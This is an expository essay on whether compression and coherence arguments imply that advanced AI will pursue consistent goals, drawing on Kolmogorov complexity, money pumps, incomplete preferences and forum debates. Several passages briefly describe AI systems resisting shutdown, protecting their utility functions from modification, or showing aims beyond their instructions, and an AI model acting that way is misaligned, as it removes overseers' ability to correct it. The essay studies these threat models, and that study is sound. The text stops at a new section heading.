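# Compression, Learned Generators and the Coherence of Goals in Advanced AI

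## The question, and what compression and coherence mean

Artificial intelligence systems become capable partly by finding compact rules behind large amounts of data. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how such systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, think this also affects what goals the systems will have. They argue, roughly, that a system cannot store a separate answer for every situation in a large and varied world, so it must compress what it observes into a smaller set of rules. On this view, a system made of a few rules acts from a few underlying principles, so a sufficiently capable system will pursue the same goals in every situation. Other researchers agree that such a system must compress what it observes but reject the conclusion. They think a very capable system might still have inconsistent goals.

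The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. "Compress" applies to observations at the start of the argument and to goals at the end, and "consistent" covers several properties that need not occur together.

A *world model* is an internal representation that a system uses to predict what will happen, including what would follow from different actions. A *policy* is the rule, however implemented, that determines what a system does given what it has observed. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent maximises expected utility when it picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

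A delivery robot can cross a bridge or take a longer road. Its utility function assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. The road always makes the parcel late, so taking it is worth 4. In dry weather, the robot's world model estimates a 0.1 chance that the bridge is flooded and the parcel will be lost, so the bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. After rain the chance is 0.7, and the bridge is worth 3. The resulting policy is to take the bridge in dry weather and the road after rain. An engineer could also have programmed that rule directly, without having the robot predict outcomes or assign them numbers, and a bystander would see the same behaviour.

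The better-known argument for consistent goals, which does not involve compression, is that an agent does best by assigning consistent numerical values to whatever it cares about and maximising their expected sum. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* reconstructs the argument this way. A common support for it is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with inconsistent preferences accepts one by one and that leaves it poorer. Rohin Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that we cannot infer that an agent has goals from its intelligence alone, without further empirical facts. The argument from compression can be read as an attempt to supply such a fact.

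### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The *description length* of a thing is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language or code. To compress the thing is to describe it in fewer bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate this with a string of ten thousand 1s. A short loop prints it, and the only part of the program that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The digits of π look random, but their description is nearly as short, because a short program can generate as many of them as anyone likes. A list of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself.

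Few strings can be compressed much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, fewer than one in 2ᵏ can shrink by more than k bits. Fewer than 0.4 percent of all files can shrink by even one byte, according to the FAQ of the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, which rewards compressing a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia. Real data can be compressed only because they have regularities, and a program that compresses them well has in some form captured those regularities.

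The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. The definition raises an obvious worry, since the shortest program in one programming language may be long in another. The standard answer is the invariance theorem. Given the shortest Java program for x, a LISP programmer can write a translator from Java to LISP once and put it in front of that program. The LISP version is then longer by the length of the translator and no more. The same trick works in the other direction, so for any two general-purpose languages

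|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages but not on x.

C is tiny compared with the length of an encyclopaedia, so the choice of language barely affects the encyclopaedia's measured complexity, but it can matter a lot for short objects. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a statement giving one particular string one particular complexity is "not very meaningful". *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to exploit this by changing an existing language so that one very short program stands for the long program that prints a favourite string. That string then has very low complexity in the new language. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

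Hundreds of bits is about the size of a goal. The phrase "maximise the number of paperclips" has 33 characters, or 264 bits at eight bits a character. When someone calls one goal simpler than another, the difference may therefore come entirely from the choice of language. The relevant language for an AI system would presumably be its own learned concepts, in which "paperclip" might be a single short symbol and "fairness" a long construction, or the reverse. Nobody can determine which from the theory. No program can compute K(x), the complexity of a string x, for every x, so practitioners use upper bounds from compressors such as gzip.

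### Why good prediction is good compression

A code can give short codewords to some events only if it gives longer ones to others. The best code gives the short ones to likely events and uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. An event with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3, and one to which the model assigns a probability of only 1/1024 takes 10.

Suppose a language model reads the beginning of a sentence and assigns the four words that actually follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Encoding them takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits. A cruder model that gives each of the four a probability of 1/16 needs 4 bits per word, or 16 in all. Arithmetic coding can produce a file of about the length each model implies. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible next words in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the piece that belongs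 to the word that occurs, and divides again. After four words, the better model has an interval of width 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/128, and specifying a number inside it takes 7 bits plus a small overhead. A decoder with the same model recovers the words by repeating the divisions.

This total is also what developers minimise when they train a language model to predict text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, therefore describe ordinary training as having a "maximum-compression objective". In their tests, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its size, compared with 32.3 percent for the standard program gzip. Chinchilla also beat the specialised formats PNG on images and FLAC on speech, although its developers had trained it mainly on text.

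Those figures leave out the size of the model. A decoder needs Chinchilla's parameters, and when Delétang and colleagues added them at two bytes each, the "compressed" file was about 140 times the size of the original (14,008 percent). The total length, given on the Hutter Prize page as L(M) + log(1/P(X|M)), is the number of bits for the model M plus the number of bits for the data X given the model. Training reduces the data part but does not directly shorten the model, and the step from "the system compresses" to "the system consists of a few rules" is an inference about the model.

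A huge network may have a much shorter description than its parameter count suggests. A network trained from a fixed starting point is fully specified by its training program and data, so a compressor can train the network as it runs instead of storing the finished parameters. According to the Hutter Prize page, very large networks have reached record code lengths on the contest file this way. But a short description of how to produce a network doesn't amount to a few principles on which the network acts, because the description includes everything the network learned from the training data, even the special cases.

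*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a good compressor also yields a good predictor if the compressor preserves order, meaning that inputs earlier in dictionary order get earlier codewords. A predictor or compressor is δ-optimal if its expected log loss or code length, respectively, exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most δ bits over a complete sample. From any efficient, order-preserving, δ-optimal compressor, one can build a δ-optimal predictor. In the other direction, from any efficient δ-optimal next-word predictor, one can build an efficient order-preserving compressor that is (δ + 2)-optimal.

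Without the order condition, good compression does not guarantee good prediction, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which most cryptographers believe in). For example, a file might open with a long stretch of scrambled digits, all generated from a short key, and print the key on its last line. A compressor that sees the whole file can store only the key. A predictor reading from left to right sees what looks like noise and reaches the key only after the digits it could have helped predict. So even where only knowledge is at stake, a compact description may exist that is useless for prediction.

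Compression and measured ability are still strongly linked. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and found a correlation of about −0.95 between benchmark scores and the bits per character each model needed to compress fresh text. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on text collected in July 2026, recent enough that the models had probably not seen it in training. Bigger models compressed better. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the compressed size fell from 8.62 percent of the original at 0.8 billion parameters to 6.24 percent at 35 billion. Better compression again correlated with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

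Both teams compared only base models, which are trained to predict text and have had no further training as assistants. Huang and colleagues explain that fine-tuned models "are no longer general-purpose compressors", because their later training covers only questions and suitable answers. This matters here, since nearly all the assistants and agents whose goals people worry about have had such training. Benchmark scores also record only whether answers are right, so they don't show whether a system would want the same things on two different days.

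### Where the idea that intelligence is compression comes from

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes the idea that effective compression can give rise to intelligence as a prevailing view. The idea is older than these models, and its theoretical core goes back to Solomonoff. Mahoney (1999) proposed replacing the Turing test with text compression, and set 1.3 bits per character as the mark of artificial intelligence because human readers guessing the next letter do about that well.

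Solomonoff's predictor mixes every program that could generate predictions, giving a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Each additional bit halves the weight, so short programs dominate until the evidence counts against them. To encode a sequence of any length, the mixture needs at most ℓ more bits than the best program of length ℓ. If the weather followed a rule that takes 500 bits to write down, not knowing the rule at the outset would add at most 500 bits to the predictor's total, however long it ran. However, no real computer can run this predictor.

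Marcus Hutter extended this predictor to make decisions and named the result AIXI. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes AIXI as interacting with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It again weights by 2^(−ℓ) all the programs that might be producing these observations and rewards, and chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) suggests that optimal intelligence may be "nothing more than optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making".

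AIXI combines a compression part, which learns about the world, with a maximisation part, which Hutter wrote into the definition. The reward comes from outside. According to the Hutter Prize page, a formal definition of intelligence needs two key concepts, compression and utility maximisation. When the slogan "compression is equivalent to general intelligence" circulated at the launch of the prize, Kinny (2006) objected in an online discussion that Hutter's 2000 paper did not mention compression. He granted that an exact model of an agent's observations would serve both to compress them and to maximise reward.

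AIXI pursues one fixed quantity in all circumstances because its designer specified that it should, so it is no evidence that compression produces such a pursuit. If anything, it is evidence against this, because the same compressor would serve a different goal if the reward were changed. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses AIXI to illustrate that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible, at least in theory.

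### Knowledge, behaviour and goals

Three things may have a short description. The first is knowledge of the world. Newton's law of gravitation replaced volumes of planetary tables with a line of algebra. An astronomer who learns the law can predict eclipses, and may use the predictions to plan a voyage or impress a king, or may just enjoy them.

However, a robot whose behaviour follows a very short policy, such as "always turn left", might have no knowledge or goals. In a less trivial case from computer chess, programmers have built tables that list a perfect move for every position with a handful of pieces left on the board, and these tables fill large disks. A short program that searches all continuations to the end would play equally well, given enough time. The search program is a *generator*, a compact procedure that produces many answers in place of a stored list. A programmer wrote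 this one, whereas the interesting generators in AI are learned.

A goal can also be short or long regardless of how much the agent knows. "Give checkmate" is short, though the knowledge that makes a strong player may be vast. A parent's hopes for a child would take pages to describe, even if the parent knew little about the world.

The three are connected. Anyone who has a world model, a goal and a planning procedure can compute a policy from them, so up to a small constant

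L(policy) ≤ L(world model) + L(goal) + L(planner).

A better-compressed world model lowers the first term on the right but does not change the goal term. The inequality also does not reverse, so a short policy does not imply a short goal, or any goal at all, as the left-turning robot shows. An argument from compressed knowledge to compressed goals needs a further premise, such as that the same pressure acts on both. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has offered one such argument, in which goals become simpler as the concepts that express them become simpler.

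A trained network may not have these divisions. It has no labelled compartment for goals, and it may use the same internal features to predict an event and to try to bring it about. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* reports Beren Millidge's view that cleanly separating a system's goals from its core intelligence is possible but takes extra resources, so we shouldn't expect it by default. If he is right, compression in one place could well affect another, though it would take an experiment to find out how and in what direction.

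### Five meanings of coherence

"Coherence" is the usual word for having one's goals in order, and people use it for at least five properties.

*Preference consistency* means that a system's choices all fit one ranking or one utility function. Somebody who picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea lacks it, since no single ranking fits all three choices. Money pumps exploit violations of this property in particular.

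*Cross-task goal consistency* means having the same final aims in different tasks and contexts. The extreme case is a *context-independent goal*, one final aim that a system pursues in every task and setting. *Goal persistence* means keeping an aim over time, through a long run or through further training that might alter it.

*Run-to-run consistency* means producing the same outcome when the same task is repeated. It doesn't measure whether a system wants anything. A novice archer aims steadily at the centre of the target but scatters arrows around it, while a clamped crossbow with a badly fitted sight sends every bolt to the same wrong spot. A related measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from scatter across runs rather than from systematic bias.

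Finally, some writers on AI forums use "coherence" to mean *internal efficiency*, the degree to which a system's parts avoid working against each other. A commenter on DragonGod's forum post, discussed next, describes growing coherence as parts of an agent learning to "not step on their own/one another's feet". The commenter expects agents to remove the conflicts they care about without ever maximising one overall utility function, so internal efficiency could increase greatly while preference consistency stayed incomplete.

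Many accounts of AI risk assume several kinds of coherence at once. DragonGod (2023), in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, defines strong coherence as decision making that is well described as maximising the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". The utility function implies preference consistency, "single" implies consistency across tasks, and "fixed" implies persistence. DragonGod doubts that intelligent systems naturally take this form, citing humans and other animals as evidence, but calls the whole post low-confidence speculation.

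Applying the five meanings to familiar cases shows how loosely they hang together. The entries below are judgements about typical examples, not measurements.

| | Preference consistency | Cross-task goal consistency | Goal persistence | Run-to-run consistency | Internal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Trivial: it makes no choices | No aims to compare | No aim to keep | Near perfect | No working parts |
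| Thermostat | High, over temperatures | Only one task | Until someone turns the dial | High | High |
| Person | Partial | Partial | High for some aims, low for others | Middling | Mixed |
| Large company | Often low | Partial | Often high | Middling | Often low |
| Chatbot with many characters | Possible within a character | Low across characters | Often only as long as the conversation | Depends on the sampling | Can be high |

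The table includes a rock because a rock easily meets some definitions of coherence. Dropped a hundred times from the same height, it lands the same way each time, so a test of repeatability alone would rank it above any human. We can also invent a utility function that its "choices" maximise, such as one that gives the top score to lying still. Coherence in either of these senses cannot by itself be what makes an advanced AI system dangerous.

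A thermostat more plausibly has a goal. It heats a cold room and stops when the room is warm, so its behaviour fits a ranking that puts temperatures near the set point first. It keeps the same set point all winter, but it does not resist when somebody turns the dial, and then it works just as steadily towards the new temperature. A goal can therefore persist through a long run without persisting through modification. Persistence through modification may matter more for AI safety, because developers rely on further training to correct their mistakes.

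People fall short of coherence in all of these senses and still accomplish a great deal. A surgeon may be meticulous in the operating theatre but careless with money, set an alarm for six and then stay in bed, and remain devoted to the same family for fifty years. DragonGod prefers to think of values as influences on decisions that particular contexts bring out, and this view fits the surgeon's behaviour better than a single utility function does. The example also shows that persistence in one aim can coexist with disorder among the others.

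A company can be inconsistent even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three directors vote on a factory, an app and a merger. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the app, then the merger, then the factory, and the third prefers the merger, then the factory, then the app. The factory beats the app, the app beats the merger, and the merger beats the factory, each by two votes to one, so the board as a whole has no ranking. The same company may still pursue profit for a century while its entire staff turns over. Capability and internal efficiency can also move in opposite directions, since a firm of a hundred thousand people may waste a larger share of its members' effort than a firm of ten and still be far more capable.

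The chatbot is the hardest case to score because the result depends on whether one assesses the characters it plays or the underlying predictor. If a user asks it to play a cautious doctor and then a pirate, each character may have orderly preferences, but the two sets conflict. Cross-task goal consistency is therefore low at the level of the characters, as the user's requests require. Another commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* considers the predictor instead and finds models of this kind "pretty strongly coherent", since what the model does in one context does not interfere with what it does in another. On that view, the model's utility function, so far as it has one, concerns only the next output.

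Repeatability is also a separate matter. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the pirate tells a different story each time. An engineer who fixes the random choices can get the same story, word for word, on every run. This makes the runs nearly as consistent as possible, but the doctor and the pirate still want different things.

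## Does the threat of exploitation force consistent preferences?

The oldest argument that intelligent systems will be coherent is about consistent preferences and relies on money pumps. Economists and philosophers developed it to explain how people ought to choose. Writers on AI safety then used it to predict that highly capable systems will not throw away things they want, and that their choices will therefore fit a utility function.

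### The axioms of expected utility

The mathematical core is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome. The theorem assumes four axioms.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
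- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when X is unlikely enough. No prize is so valuable that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

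An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The size of a utility means nothing by itself. If we doubled all the delivery robot's utilities, so that an on-time parcel had a utility of 20 and a late one 8, the robot would make the same choices.

Nothing in the theorem explains why an agent should satisfy the axioms. Money pumps are the usual attempt to explain it.

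### How a money pump works

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to exchange what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C for A and one unit, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C, and finally A for B, each time for another unit. The agent now has A again but is three units poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. As with the tea, coffee and cocoa, no utility function fits these preferences.

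The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) tells this story about pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He calls the agent's behaviour a "dominated strategy", meaning that another available strategy does strictly better, in this case refusing every trade. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings would let the agent escape the pump, so escaping it does not determine what the agent should want.

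Yudkowsky also describes a money pump against violations of independence. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, yet also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

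A host can exploit the contradiction with a switch that selects either a certain $1 million or a 90 percent chance of $5 million. The host sets the switch to the certain $1 million and announces a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the player gets whatever the switch selects. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to the larger prize. If the coin then lands tails, the player prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

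An agent can lose in this way even when no one is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people for less money. Once he has corrected all such mistakes, he will spend roughly as if he put the same price on every life, even if he would be horrified to name that price.

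### From money pumps to advanced AI

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the argument about AI as follows:

1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

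Writers typically add that such systems will have recognisable goals, seek resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

Yudkowsky is more cautious and accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he thinks humans would be unable to see the remaining mistakes of a much more intelligent machine, so it would look coherent to us. He offers expected utility as an "interim answer" to what such a machine would approximately look like, and describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not proofs.

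The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examines a similar argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. According to a summary by Riley Harris, Bales rejects all three of its claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected-utility maximisers will do. The most precise objections to the second claim concern completeness.

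### Incomplete preferences

An agent can choose between two options without ranking them, so having to choose doesn't make its preferences complete. Thornley says an agent has a *preferential gap* between two options when it neither prefers one nor is exactly indifferent. We can tell a gap from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn if the egg comes with a dollar. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2013), Bales, Cohen and Handfield consider incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life, although the standard theory treats people who have them as irrational.

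A nurse might be unable to rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo, even if either salary changed by €5,000 a year. On Monday she can accept the Lisbon job at €60,000. If she declines, on Tuesday she can choose between the Oslo job and the Lisbon job at €55,000. She knows all this in advance. Her preferences permit her to decline on Monday, and they permit her to choose Lisbon on Tuesday. If she does both, she earns €5,000 a year less than if she had accepted the same job on Monday.

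However, her preferences don't require her to do both. Thornley proposes that such an agent follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the nurse has declined Lisbon at €60,000, she rules out Lisbon at €55,000 and goes to Oslo. She therefore ends up either in Lisbon on the higher salary or in Oslo, and she didn't prefer any other available option to the one she gets. Following the rule doesn't require her to act against her preferences, because she didn't prefer Lisbon at €55,000 to Oslo.

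The same rule would not help the agent with cyclic preferences. Once that agent has exchanged A for C, the rule forbids it to take B, which it likes less than the A it gave up. But it prefers B to C, so it can obey the rule only by acting against a preference. Thornley's proof that the rule never requires this assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from its later choices. So the threat of loss gives an agent a reason to avoid cycles in its preferences but not to close gaps in them.

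The other axioms are affected too. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms, but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Thornley finds similar problems in the other results called coherence theorems. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker offers a set of bets that guarantee the agent a loss, constrain the agent's probabilities but not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument for expected utility, concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences.

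Rohin Shah replied in the comments on Thornley's post with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can name a price for every switch from one situation to another, and never loses money on a series of switches that ends where it began. Then the agent will not pay for all three switches in a cycle from A to B, B to C and C back to A. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than establishing expected-utility maximisation. Shah had himself noted that an agent able to price every switch already has complete preferences. They ended up agreeing on most of the substance, but not on whether earlier writers had really made the mistake Thornley described.

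John Wentworth and David Lorell hold that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. For example, the nurse might act like a committee of two, one member favouring Lisbon and the other Oslo, who can each veto any move. She has the Lisbon job at €55,000. She could exchange it for the Oslo job today, and exchange that for the Lisbon job at €60,000 tomorrow. The Lisbon member vetoes the first exchange, so the nurse never gets a raise that both members want. The members would do better to make a deal in advance, and enough such deals might together produce a complete ranking.

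Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) counters this argument with theorems on how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. The committee can miss a better outcome because it judges each exchange separately. If it compared whole plans, it would see that making both exchanges is better than making neither, without having to rank Lisbon against Oslo.

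A further worry, known in this debate as trammelling, is that each refusal restricts what an agent following Thornley's rule may do later. After declining Lisbon at €60,000, the nurse acts like someone who prefers Oslo to Lisbon at €55,000. After enough refusals, she might be hard to distinguish from someone with a complete ranking. A commenter on Petersen's post objects that his proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", so that it happens at the start instead of gradually. Thornley wants to use decision theory to design agents with no preference about when people shut them down, and his proposal relies on preferential gaps. If the gaps close as the agent acts, the safety benefit may be lost.

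An agent's preferences can be incomplete and still orderly. Robert Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) shows that dropping completeness from a standard list of axioms replaces the single expected-utility function with a set of them. The agent then prefers one option to another only when all the functions in the set agree. An advanced system could therefore avoid every sure loss while having several lasting aims that it never fully weighs against each other.

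### Would an advanced system avoid every loss?

An agent with cyclic preferences may never be offered the trades that would exploit it. A shopper whose preferences among three brands of coffee are cyclic loses nothing if the shop stocks only two. An agent can also avoid exploitation by changing its behaviour rather than its preferences, for instance by refusing further trades once it notices it is back where it started. The player in the Allais game could decide beforehand not to touch the switch.

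Yudkowsky's point about human observers doesn't remove this difficulty. A system may look coherent to us because it has consistent preferences, or because we haven't given it the choices that would expose an inconsistency. In the second case, we could not safely predict what it would do when such choices came up. Researchers can look for preference cycles directly in existing language models.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

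Shah's main objection would apply even if all advanced systems maximised expected utility. Take any policy whatever, and write h for everything that has happened so far and a for the next action. Now define a utility function by

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy gets the maximum score at every step. By this standard, a robot that only twitches is a perfect expected-utility maximiser. So is the agent that went round the money pump, if we award it a point each time it pays to exchange A for C, C for B or B for A. Under that scoring, it spent its three units on exactly what it wanted. As AI Impacts observes, an airline that sells someone a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home has not money-pumped a customer who wanted to visit Paris.

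A money pump therefore shows that an agent has lost something only if we already know what sort of thing the agent cares about. Any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function over whole histories. Requiring the function to depend only on outcomes, such as how much money the agent ends up with, rules out many behaviours, but that requirement needs its own justification.

Defenders of the original argument reply that training provides one. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. A policy that gives up resources only to end up where it started gets poor results, so training will tend to remove it, even if a contrived utility function could justify its behaviour. This is a good reason to expect that systems trained on outcomes will often act as if they cared about outcomes. But the reason comes from how people build AI, and in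 his comments on Thornley's post Shah accepts that there are plausible arguments for goal-directed AI that don't rest on coherence.

The forum post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will ...* offers more useful examples than the twitching robot, which one could dismiss because nobody would want to build it. In one example, a trading system maximises only profit. A second system's utility function gives it a point for copying the first whenever the first would make a legal trade, and a point for making no trade whenever the first would break the law. The second system also maximises a utility function, and it would be profitable and law-abiding. Likewise, a chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any human without trying to hack its opponent's computer.

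The post concedes that such agents may be harder to train. A trading firm learns its profit or loss every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. This difference in feedback could push a system towards caring only about outcomes, even if its developers also wanted it to respect rules.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. One possible remedy is to compare description lengths. The utility function invented for the twitching robot takes at least as many bits to write down as the robot's policy, so it doesn't explain the policy.

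### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace of AI Impacts agrees that coherence arguments do not logically exclude any behaviour, but thinks they can still show that some behaviour is more likely. An inconsistent agent may have a reason to reform itself. Its designers, or a selection process that favours success, may also make it more consistent, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

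Grace also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can rationalise its behaviour. She imagines an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades for $2 to get morning classes, and then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, and cannot attend the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant just likes agreeing to offers. But if its internal workings actually make it favour better memberships and lower prices, and weigh the two differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

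Grace expects an agent that reforms its inconsistent preferences to become a less conflicted version of itself. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire to ride a dolphin. She also expects the agent to pursue its existing aims more forcefully, because it will waste less. She presents these as plausible hypotheses. They depend on the agent having something like preferences inside it, which is uncertain for a trained network.

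Nobody knows how strongly the threat of exploitation pushes agents toward consistent preferences. Grace notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais case. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the prospect of loss will change an agent from within only if roughly four conditions hold. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough for it to bother responding. It must respond by becoming more consistent, rather than concluding that losing money is fine because each exchange was good. It must also be able to change its own preferences.

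An ordinary chatbot meets few of these conditions. The gym assistant doesn't pay the extra dollar, and it may have no way to retrain itself. Its user and its developer have reasons to correct it, so most of the pressure on such systems would come from training and competition. That pressure would apply mainly to mistakes that people notice and care about, so other inconsistencies could persist.

### Capable processes and coherent entities

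A writer under the pseudonym 1a3orn doubts that training a system to be capable will make it coherent. People who want to be more effective earn money, make powerful friends and study useful subjects. People who want to resolve conflicts among their desires do different things, such as taking long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted. Becoming capable mostly requires knowledge of the world, while becoming coherent requires knowing and changing oneself, and an agent with limited computing power has to divide it between the two. 1a3orn adds that both people and language models pick up a tangle of habits from others long before they can examine those habits. 1a3orn acknowledges that the comparison with humans is suggestive but not a proof.

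In reply, one commenter argued that the need for coherence comes from tasks, not from minds. Suppose a system has to design, test and manufacture a new drug. It must take thousands of actions in several fields over many months, and it will fail if it keeps changing its goal. The longer and more varied the task, the more the process that completes it must resemble an agent with that task as its goal. If competitors try to distract or deceive the system, it also has to resist them.

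1a3orn largely accepts this, but distinguishes the process from the model that runs it. A model might work steadily on the drug in one run and just as steadily on a rival's drug in another, so the model itself would have no aim common to both. This distinction would matter less for a single run that lasted for years and covered many projects. The commenter also suggested that the parts of a mind with long-term aims would gradually bring the others under control. 1a3orn thinks that training data and the environment usually have more influence on how a mind develops, and that they may favour other parts.

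Commenters disagree about whether current models have aims beyond the task at hand. 1a3orn observes that models generally do not try to obtain more tasks, as they might if they liked completing them. Another commenter cites experiments on two earlier models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and argues that a desire to follow the current instructions could not fully explain what those models did.

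### Which kinds of coherence the arguments support

Money pumps bear most directly on preference consistency, but even there they are much better evidence against cycles in preferences than against gaps. Grace's argument extends to internal efficiency, since an agent that stops undoing its own work wastes less. The reply to 1a3orn supports goal persistence within a long run but does not show that a system would keep its goal through further training. Steve Omohundro, who originated the exploitation argument about AI, also argued that systems would protect their utility functions from modification, but he assumed from the start that they had goals.

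None of this establishes that an agent's goals are consistent across tasks, because the context can be part of what the agent cares about. Grace considers an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. The agent has no internal conflict, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner may have a reason to change it, if the owner would never pay thirteen dollars for a ball and the agent spends fifteen because it is Tuesday.

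The chatbot that plays a doctor in one conversation and a pirate in another is in a similar position. If the two characters shared a bank account, the doctor might pay ten coins for a medicine chest that the pirate later sold for four. Both would gain by agreeing on what a medicine chest is worth. But they could agree on every price and still spend their shares of the money on different things, the doctor on curing patients and the pirate on buying a ship.

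The threat of exploitation doesn't force an agent to choose consistently from run to run either. An agent that is indifferent between two options can toss a coin, and the nurse could choose Lisbon on one run and Oslo on another, without losing anything in either case.

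## When a goal is the shortest description of behaviour

A goal is more useful when it shortens the description of behaviour. If we know that a woman is walking to the station, we can predict most of her turns without a list of them. The utility function invented for the twitching robot does not do this, because it is no shorter than the robot's policy. Some philosophers and computer scientists use compression as a test for goals, and say that a system has a goal to the extent that naming the goal compresses its behaviour.

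### Real patterns

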